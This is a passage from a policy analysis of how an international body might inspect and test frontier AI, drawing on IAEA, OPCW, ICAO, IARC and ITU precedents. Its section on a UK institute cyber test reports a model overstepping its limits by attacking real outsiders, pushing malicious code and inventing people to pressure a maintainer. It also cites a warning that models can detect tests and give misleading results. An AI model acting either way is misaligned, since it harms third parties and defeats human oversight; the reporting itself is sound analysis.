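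Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that no country can offer safe access to sites under attack, and that the agency had stopped work first. He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. The argument about safe access is partly persuasive for the bombed sites. But the June 2025 strikes left 13 declared facilities unaffected, and a year later the agency said it had no recent information on the status of any declared facility except Bushehr. Iran could have sent written reports without endangering inspectors. The agency has found that it cannot rule out diversion, and a state can prevent a firmer finding by keeping inspectors away.

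Iran's experience may make other governments wary of telling inspectors where their most valuable sites are, because enemies could use the same information to choose targets. A state that feared an attack on its data centres would want strong guarantees about who could read its AI declarations.

### Chemical plants and trade secrets

The OPCW is a closer model than the IAEA for an AI inspectorate, because it routinely inspects private companies that make ordinary products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows thousands of chemicals that have legitimate uses and could also be misused. It lists the most worrying ones in three schedules. States declare plants that handle these chemicals above certain amounts, and many other plants that could be converted to make them. The OPCW then selects sites to inspect, and before the pandemic it carried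 out around 240 industry inspections a year.

At a plant, inspectors compare the equipment, records and stocks with the declaration, and look for signs of banned chemicals. The company may have trade secrets to protect from competitors, so the convention includes an annex on confidentiality. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and the company can negotiate what they see, for instance by covering a control panel unrelated to the declared activity. A commission handles disputes over leaks.

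The analytical equipment can also protect company secrets. Inspectors can run a chemical analyser in a "blinded" mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so the other ingredients stay hidden. An equivalent for AI would be a device that showed whether a training run was within an agreed limit without revealing the model or its data.

Under the convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection almost anywhere on that member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper, this right is stronger than anything in the IAEA's ordinary safeguards, but no state has ever used it. Governments may worry about revealing their intelligence, provoking a request in return, or being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

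Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) were at first responsible only for establishing whether chemical attacks in Syria had happened, not who had carried them out. A joint investigation with the UN named culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 Britain led a proposal to give the OPCW itself the task of identifying those responsible. It passed by 82 votes to 24, more than the required two-thirds of those voting.

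Russia and others argued that the convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame and that this was a matter for the Security Council. Supporters replied that an organisation that upholds a ban must be able to say who broke it. The new team attributed several attacks to Syria's air force, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The decision to let the OPCW assign blame gave it a useful power that no veto could remove, but led to years of arguments over its budget and impartiality. It would be better for an AI treaty to state from the start whether inspectors may name the responsible party.

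### What an AI inspector could count

For AI, the most countable things are chips, data centres and training runs.

| What a state could declare | How an inspector might check it | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers and physical counts | Smuggle chips, or spread them over many small sites |
| Data centres | Building plans, visits, power use and satellite images | Build hidden rooms, or disguise a site as something else |
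| Training runs | Logs, monitoring devices, and repeating part of a run to see if the results match | Falsify logs, or pass off training as serving customers |

The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material would suit AI chips fairly well. If a company starts with 100,000 chips, buys 20,000 and scraps 5,000, it should have 115,000. If inspectors find 114,200, then 800 are missing, and serial numbers could show which ones. But there is no agreed equivalent for chips of the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb.

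*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six largely independent methods for checking rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. It also applies the IAEA's check on building designs to data centres, to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Satellite images, including infrared ones, could help find undeclared sites.

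Searches for large hidden sites become less useful as developers get better at training a model across many smaller ones. Records that track each chip from factory to owner could still work, as could whistleblowers. But much of the monitoring equipment is still unbuilt or untested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

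That is a reasonable answer to the engineering problem, but it makes the political one harder. A government that won't trust a monitoring device may be even less willing to let foreign inspectors into its best data centre. The OPCW's confidentiality rules would help, although a frontier model is more valuable than the chemical recipes they protect.

### Why compute is not like plutonium

Many proposals measure a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. In practice the chips achieve 40 per cent of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

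100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about thirty times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. An inspector could count the chips and look up their top speed, but would need the company's logs or a monitoring device for the other two figures. If the chips ran at 30 per cent of top speed, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶, and at 50 per cent it would be 3.9 × 10²⁶. A legal limit of 3 × 10²⁶ would fall between the two, so an inspector who did not know the true percentage could not tell whether the company had broken it.

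An inspector who arrives late can still weigh plutonium, but the computing operations used to train an AI model leave behind only the model and some records. Chips can also switch between training models and serving customers within a day.

A fixed compute limit also becomes less useful over time, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is now. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds a year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train would need only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ two years later, far below a limit set to catch the first run. A developer may also save compute by training on a stronger model's answers, or improve a finished model's results by running it longer on each question.

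Chips are therefore more like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, than like plutonium. Counting them is still valuable because it gives an upper limit on what a country could do in a given time. Training a frontier AI model takes a large number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. But the count has to be continuous. The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and can no longer estimate how many machines Iran has.

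### Giving the work to the IAEA

Most people who call for "an IAEA for AI" want a new body on the same model. Giving the work to the IAEA itself would avoid repeating the years it took to set that agency up. On paper, the IAEA is far better suited to verification than the ITU because it already has inspectors with diplomatic protection, experience handling confidential information, seats reserved for advanced states and the ability to report directly to the Security Council.

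The IAEA's legal authority is limited to atomic energy. Amending its Statute requires a two-thirds vote and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members. In 1999 the members approved a modest amendment to enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43, and it has still not come into force. A separate AI treaty could name the IAEA as its inspector, but many members would probably insist on amending the Statute before the agency took on work so far from its purpose.

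The IAEA would also need largely different staff for AI inspections, since expertise in measuring uranium is of little use in examining training logs. Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, already expects its workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

A bigger drawback is that the IAEA has its strongest rights in countries other than the United States and China, where an AI inspectorate would need to start. Its full safeguards apply to states that gave up nuclear weapons, while those two choose which of their civilian facilities to offer. They would also bring the dispute over Iran into meetings about AI, and a failure in AI verification could damage confidence in nuclear inspections, which the world can't easily replace.

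### Certifying national AI regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a less intrusive system modelled on ICAO, in which an international organisation would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would set minimum standards for national AI regulation and check whether each government had adequate laws and enforced them. National regulators would oversee the companies. Participating states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips and other inputs to them. The plan does not cover military AI.

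The arrangement has advantages. International auditors would rarely need to handle a model, so developers would risk exposing fewer secrets, and governments would keep control over their own companies. Weak regulators would get a list of faults to fix, as Nigeria's did. The ITU could in principle run a similar programme, but its members would first have to agree on AI safety standards to audit against.

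The 737 MAX, however, shows the risk of relying on the regulator. If experienced aviation officials could leave too much to Boeing, a new AI regulator could easily accept a developer's account of tests it could not repeat. Slow follow-up would also be a problem, because more than two and a half years passed between Nigeria's audit and the follow-up visit, and in that time a regulator might have to learn to test several generations of models. ICAO can also audit against standards developed over eighty years, whereas experts still disagree about how to tell whether a frontier model is safe.

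Import bans would also be hard to enforce. Officials can see which airline has landed, but they can't easily tell whether the designer of a shirt or a piece of software used an uncertified model. A ban on everything made with the help of AI might cover most of a country's trade, and that country could challenge it under world trade rules. Blocking online AI services would be more practical, at least where a government could identify the provider.

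Refusing to sell chips would probably hurt more, and the comparison with Thailand works fairly well here. A country that wanted large data centres but could not make its own advanced chips would have good reason to improve its regulator. The comparison is weaker for the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, and for China, which is developing its own. Other governments could refuse to certify either country, but they would have to be willing to do without its AI.

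## Money, staff, secrets and access to AI models

An agency could certify national AI regulators and leave most of the testing to them. If it tested frontier models itself, it would need computing power, specialists, secure offices and developers willing to let it use their unreleased models. The ITU has very little of this, and even a well-funded national institute has found the work harder than it expected.

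### What an evaluation needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates the scale of resources involved. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

An institute needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release, and often a version with some safety filters switched off. Staff then design tasks, run the model on them many times and read the records of what it did. They need secure systems throughout, since a good test of hacking ability can produce working methods of attack. The developer will also want a contract that specifies what the testers may keep, who may see it and what happens if it leaks.

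Computing is expensive partly because a single attempt tells a tester so little. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This comes to 18 per cent for ten attempts and 87 per cent for a hundred. A tester who could afford only ten attempts would probably miss a weakness that an attacker who could afford a hundred would probably exploit. AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that policymakers who rely on cheaper ones may underestimate a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

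Some useful assessments need few people. METR, an American non-profit that studies frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. Even the ITU could pay for that many staff. But METR was studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, and it could do this largely from the company's own records. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

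### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, staff at the UK institute compared two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, over 122 runs. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

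The testers had deliberately left the internet connection open and the developers' cyber filters off, as was common practice. They had not instructed the models to leave outsiders alone, because that instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat the task as impossible to finish within the rules.

The institute's security team noticed odd traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then had to reconstruct what the models had done, warn the people affected and work with the platform that hosted the project to clean up. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute later searched about 40,000 records of older tests for similar behaviour. It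 is now building monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test.

Anthropic reports four other incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

An international evaluator would need staff who could stop a test immediately, and enough of them to search thousands of records afterwards. It could also avoid the riskiest tests, but those are the tests from which governments learn most about what an attacker might do with a model.

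### The ITU's budget

Each ITU member state chooses how many "contributory units" to pay, whereas most UN bodies charge members according to a scale based largely on national income. A unit costs 318,000 Swiss francs a year. Member states have chosen just under 356 units between them, worth 113 million francs a year, according to ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025). The total budget for 2026 is 160 million francs, and most of the rest comes from company membership fees, charges for satellite filings and sales of publications.

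At about 1.1 francs to the pound, AISI's funding is roughly 73 million francs a year. That is 45 per cent of the ITU's whole budget for 2026, and more than five times the 13.9 million francs allotted to its standards sector. (The sector also gets translation and computing services from the General Secretariat.) To raise another 73 million from its members, the ITU would have to add about 205,000 francs to the price of a unit, an increase of 64 per cent. A testing team with a quarter of AISI's funding would still require an increase of 16 per cent.

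Members have discussed raising the price of the unit in future, according to the RCC, but for 2026 and 2027 the ITU planned for "zero nominal growth", meaning that the price stays the same in francs even if costs rise. Voluntary contributions could fill the gap, although donors usually tie them to particular projects and can stop paying. These contributions came to 24.5 million francs in 2025, according to ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026). The largest, 4.4 million from UNICEF, was for a project that connects schools to the internet.

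The ITU has roughly 700 to 800 staff for all its work. Its 2026 report on AI lists more than 100 AI activities and describes over 40 staff as "active AI curators". The curators contribute to the AI for Good programme and are not a testing team. The ITU says the activities range from school AI clubs to an advice service for farmers in Lesotho. It also helps run the secretariat of the UN's scientific panel on AI. One project gives researchers shared computing, open data and models to experiment with. This could help a university in a poorer country, but it is not a secure laboratory for unreleased models.

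The same report says the ITU had asked for more money for AI. In March 2026 the secretariat requested one million francs, in ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), from savings that it mostly did not expect to recur. The Council agreed in May, in an ITU resolution of the same title, and earmarked the money for 18 consultants and short-term staff for AI for Good over two years. That is about 56,000 francs each, in one of the world's most expensive cities. The secretariat wanted the money mainly to support its role in bringing people together, and it did not propose a testing service.

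The ITU was also cutting costs. According to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026), its 2026–27 budget includes a reduction of 6 million francs, and by May the secretariat had found half of that by spending less on consultants and travel. Some Council members wanted even fewer outside contractors. The ITU was taking about 14 months to process satellite filings, against a target of around four. States and companies depend on those filings, so there is a strong case for spending any spare money on processing them. The Doha conference added more competing priorities. Gibson lists submarine cables, disaster warnings and radio spectrum for lunar missions among them.

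Even office space is a difficulty for now, because the ITU is rebuilding its headquarters and plans to have staff share desks in its remaining buildings during construction. Most staff can probably manage with this, but it is a bad arrangement for people handling a company's secrets.

### The UN's money crisis and the American withdrawals

The wider UN has a more urgent money problem. In January 2026 Secretary-General Guterres warned governments that the organisation risked financial collapse. Members owed nearly 1.6 billion dollars in dues at the end of 2025. Also in January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, about half of them UN bodies, and the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect.

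The ITU was not among the 66. American officials said they wanted to focus on standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, and gave the ITU as an example. The United States also had its own candidate to protect, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who won her second term in Doha without an opponent, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

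The ITU has its own budget, so the unpaid UN dues do not directly reduce its income. But American support for the ITU seems to be motivated by competition over telecoms standards, and the same government rejects global governance of AI. If the ITU began testing American models against Washington's wishes, the United States could pay for fewer units, within limits set by the ITU's constitution, or leave. This gives the other members a financial reason to be cautious, as well as political ones.

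### Keeping a developer's secrets

More money would not solve the problem of secrecy. UN agencies recruit from many countries, so citizens of rival states work in the same offices. A national government can vet the people who handle its secrets and prosecute those who leak them, but the UN has no security clearance that the US and China would both trust. If the ITU excluded one country's citizens from an AI team, that country would object.

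Governments also pay directly for some junior ITU staff. According to the ITU, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology paid 144,889 francs for a "Junior Professional Officer" in 2025, and France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom paid for similar posts. This is ordinary practice in the UN and is not evidence of spying. But the same Chinese ministry oversees CAICT, the academy leading work on a testing system based on an ITU benchmark. An American developer would reasonably want to know who was paying the people with access to its model.

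The 1947 convention on specialised agencies protects an AI developer's files from seizure while the agency holds them, but it also protects the agency, and its staff in their official role, from lawsuits. A developer whose secrets leaked might therefore have nobody to sue unless the agency waived its immunity.

The convention requires agencies to provide a way to settle private disputes. A testing contract could therefore name arbitrators and fix the damages in advance, but an award could not make a leaked secret confidential again. A software maintainer harmed by a badly run test would have no contract and would have to rely on whatever procedure the agency offered. The United States never joined the convention and grants immunities under its own law.

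Hackers have broken into UN agencies before. ICAO suffered a serious intrusion in 2016. In 2019, attackers got into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, and the UN did not tell most of the staff whose data was at risk. Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in 2018 with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Companies and national governments suffer intrusions too, but each additional organisation that holds a model's weights gives hackers another target.

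An agency could lower the risk of theft by never holding a model's weights. It could test the model over a secure connection to the developer's computers, or send staff to the developer's offices. A thief who broke into the agency might then get test questions and results, but not the model. But the developer could see the questions and would control the connection, which would considerably help a company that had something to hide.

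### What METR could not publish

Developers can also limit what an evaluator says afterwards. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November 2026 assessment of the company before it was published. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it. According to the assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

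METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or three times. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because outside experts who might interpret the evidence differently cannot see it.

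The agreement still left METR free to criticise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Heavy redaction can also be avoided. Earlier in the year, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

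A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions in the November assessment. On 4 December, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

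A UN agency would find it harder to work under such an agreement than METR does. METR can accept a company's terms or decline the work, but the ITU answers to 194 governments, and many of them would want to see the evidence behind a finding. They might ignore the finding if the agency refused to share the evidence, but if it did share it, the developer would probably not invite the agency back. METR's right to disclose that material was redacted is a reasonable minimum for any such contract, though a government that disliked a finding could still dismiss it because the evidence was secret.

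### Sponsors and the AI for Good Commission

The ITU's AI work already depends partly on companies. The ITU's list of contributions shows that sponsors gave about 2.6 million francs for the 2025 AI for Good summit. The Swiss foreign ministry gave the most, 260,000 francs, followed by the law firm DLA Piper with 250,000. China Telecom gave 187,500 and Microsoft 180,000. Organisations listed under China gave about 760,000 francs in total and those listed under the United States about 740,000, so neither country dominated.

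These sums are small beside the ITU's regular budget, which comes mostly from governments. A conference can take sponsorship without much harm, but a testing service may have to publish unfavourable findings about a sponsor. CAICT gave 50,000 francs to the 2025 summit, and its testing initiative was launched at the same event a year later. The payment is not evidence of a deal, but an evaluator would be wise to refuse money from anyone with an interest in its results. AI for Good would find it difficult to refuse such money. When the Council approved the 18 temporary posts, it also asked for a report on the platform's outside funding and how the ITU could sustain it.

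The membership of the AI for Good Global Commission raises a similar worry about whose advice the ITU hears. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, helped to launch the commission, and its members include executives but nobody from civil society or universities. The open letter of protest to Bogdan-Martin argued that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear from people AI has harmed.

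In its report on the 2025 contributions, the ITU said the range of donors reflected "strong multi-stakeholder engagement" and credited sponsorship with helping more people take part. Civil society groups did attend the July summit. The commission is also meant to widen access to technology, not to make rules. It is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010.

These are fair points about a commission that promotes internet access, but they would be inadequate for one that advised on safety tests, because the companies would have a much more direct interest in the outcome. The ITU would then need to include independent researchers and people affected by AI, and keep executives out of decisions about their own products.

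### Who decides which testers get in

For now, developers mostly decide who can test an unreleased model. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. AISI's access also comes through close working relationships with companies. This cooperation has produced valuable findings, but a company can offer less access next time, and an evaluator that relies on its goodwill may be reluctant to antagonize it.

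The US government also gets early access to models through agreements with developers. In 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering major new models before and after release. The companies signed voluntarily, but the government probably has the power to keep other testers out.

An ITU team could test a model only if the developer consented and the US government did not block it. American export controls can treat sharing technology with a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. The government could probably use these controls to stop a company from giving an unreleased model to an international team. A treaty could oblige the United States to allow such access, but only if the United States joined.

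Models with downloadable weights are an important exception, because anyone with enough computing power can test them without the developer's permission. They can also remove many of the safeguards. An international team could start with these models and publish everything except the most dangerous details. It would gain experience and help countries that have no institute of their own, but its results would come after release, when nobody could recall the model.

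## A separate unit inside an existing agency

An AI testing team inside the ITU would answer to 194 governments, compete for money with the ITU's work on satellite filings, and belong to the same agency as a summit that AI companies sponsor. Governments could avoid some of these problems by having the ITU, or another agency, house the team without running it. The agency would sign contracts, employ the staff and provide the offices, while a separate board decided what to test.

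A unit hosted by an existing agency needs no new treaty, because it uses the agency's legal personality, meaning the capacity to make contracts, own property and claim immunity. The UN system has many such units. Their independence depends mostly on who controls their money and findings, which varies widely from one founding document to another.

### Cancer, climate and food

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) is part of the World Health Organization (WHO) but has its own council. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme are the parent organizations of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research and has its secretariat at the WMO. The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes food standards for the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

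| | IARC | IPCC | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Resolution and statute of the WHO's assembly, 1965 | Decisions of the WMO and the UN Environment Programme, 1988 | Resolutions of the FAO in 1961 and the WHO in 1963 |
| Members | Roughly 30 states that apply and pay | 195 governments | 188 states and the European Union |
| Who controls the budget | A council of the participating states | All member governments, using a trust fund of mostly voluntary contributions | The FAO and the WHO |
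| Who controls the findings | Invited experts | Scientists write the reports, and governments approve the summaries | Experts give advice, and governments adopt the standards |

IARC had its hardest test after March 2015, when seventeen invited experts classified glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Documents from later lawsuits showed that Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, had planned a campaign against the finding before it came out. European and American regulators disagreed with the finding, and in 2016 an expert meeting run by the FAO and IARC's own parent, the WHO, concluded that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer. The conclusions differed partly because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators assess how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. Republicans in the US Congress then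 questioned American funding for the agency.

IARC kept the classification, and neither the WHO nor the council of participating states overruled it, which is about as much protection as a hosted body can expect. IARC's own conduct was less impressive. It discouraged its experts from releasing drafts requested under US freedom of information law, and an adviser to the meeting later took paid work from lawyers suing Monsanto.

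At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers, the most widely read part of each report, line by line, although the scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. In Berlin in April 2014, several fast-growing economies objected to charts that sorted countries' emissions by income group, because the charts showed how much of the recent growth in emissions came from countries like theirs. They got the charts removed from the summary but could not remove them from the full report.

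At Codex, expert advice is more separate from the final decision. A joint FAO and WHO expert committee had proposed safe limits for residues in meat of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. The United States wanted Codex to adopt the limits, but the EU, China and Russia, which banned the drug, opposed them. Codex normally works by consensus, but in July 2012 it voted, and the limits passed by 69 to 67. Such a narrow vote on a scientific question was unlikely to persuade many of the opponents, and they kept their bans.

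IARC is the best model for AI testing because its participating states choose and fund the programme but do not vote on the results. However, only WHO members can participate in IARC, so a state that leaves the WHO, as the United States did in January 2026, also loses its basis for belonging to the cancer agency. A testing unit set up the same way could lose an important member over that state's dispute with the host agency, even if the state had no dispute with the unit itself.

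### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN already has a hosted body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel. It performs scientific assessment, the least intrusive of the five safety functions. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The panel summarises existing research in an annual report. It may describe policy choices but not prescribe them, and military AI is outside its remit.

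Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have on the Panel. Oweke represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that these countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and that richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. An outside proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have put a council of 40 states beside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, which is closer to IARC's arrangement. The final resolution includes neither a council nor rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on the rules, so the Panel has to write its own.

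The ITU helped to choose the members from more than 2,600 applicants. It reviewed the candidates with UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The same three bodies supply staff for the secretariat, which the digital office coordinates. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give the secretariat to that office and wanted to draw on expertise from across the UN. He also describes UN agencies competing over mandates as donations shrink, and lobbying governments for positions that favour them. Any agency that hosted an AI unit would also be tempted to use it to win money and mandates.

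The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025. Six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the members and voted against them. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay also voting against it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

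The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the United States also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, saying the nominee had links to a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish a procedure for using evidence and handling disagreements.

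### A report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The Panel needs to be much faster because AI changes so quickly, but this leaves outside scientists less time to find mistakes.

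The Panel's report supports part of the case for an international testing service. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that institutions able to provide independent assessments are still "embryonic". It also warned that some AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and produce misleading results. The Panel did not test any of this itself, because its job is to review existing research.

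The founding resolution limits the Panel's support to "existing resources" and voluntary contributions, so funding was a concern from the beginning. When a journalist asked Guterres how a UN that was running out of money could pay for the Panel, he said he was sure there would be many possibilities for funding, according to a UN transcript. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic fund, then gave money or help in kind. In June, Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings.

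### Independence asserted and shown

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden responded with *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the report named the donors without giving amounts or conditions, and that the members' declarations of interest were missing. They also objected that it presented a smooth consensus, although the Panel's mandate is to record disagreement as well. In their view, the Panel warned about developers testing their own models and then relied heavily on evidence from developers. They said explicitly that none of this was evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had supported creating the Panel as a member of the UN advisory body that proposed it.

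The Panel has some safeguards for its independence, so the article goes a little too far in claiming that its documents do not address independence from industry or governments at all. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The United Nations University employs the three people who helped with drafting, but they report to the Panel on the content. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The General Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, but the resolution gives it no power to edit the report, so on this point the Panel is better protected than the IPCC.

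The complaint about members' interests is much stronger. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Readers cannot check whether a member with shares in an AI company worked on the passage about that company's industry. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. The resolution does call for public disclosure of voluntary contributions, but a list of donors without amounts seems barely enough to satisfy it.

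The Panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, had described its safeguards to the General Assembly on 19 June, before the criticism appeared. The EU had asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had links to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Ressa cited the members' diversity, their service as individuals, collective drafting in which "dissent stays visible", and continued engagement with every region. She had earlier called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it.

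These safeguards make it harder for one member to slip something into the text. They do little about interests that many members share, such as research funding from the same industry. Ressa's list did not include a committee on conflicts or rules about when a member must withdraw. Her promise of visible dissent also fits poorly with the consensus that Tucker and colleagues found in the published text.

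Some members have also shown independence through their actions. Panel member Sonia Livingstone signed the open letter protesting the ITU's AI for Good commission. Two of the nine rapporteurs who supported the Panel's report were ITU employees. People should not have to judge a body's independence from anecdotes like these.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such conflicts are a reason to publish the declarations of interest, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. The Panel could do this before its first full report in 2027. A conflict of interest does not make a finding wrong, and AI experts with no connection to the industry are hard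 to find. The IPCC adopted its formal policy on conflicts only in 2011, 23 years after its founding and after an embarrassing mistake about Himalayan glaciers.

### The Global Dialogue

The Panel presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days that the same resolution created. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part. The meeting cannot make or enforce rules. It alternates between Geneva and New York. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the opening session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat.

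The preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap more than this suggests, because a government that wants help with AI may well want help testing it. According to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, told the meeting that a lack of "oversight capacity" was one of the least-discussed divides between countries.

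Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, later praised the meeting for giving developing countries and civil society more room than usual, but found that it had no clear path from discussion to action and that the United States had taken little or no part. Researchers had already documented many of the harms it discussed, so another forum to describe them adds little. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits, but it would need powers that governments have not given it.

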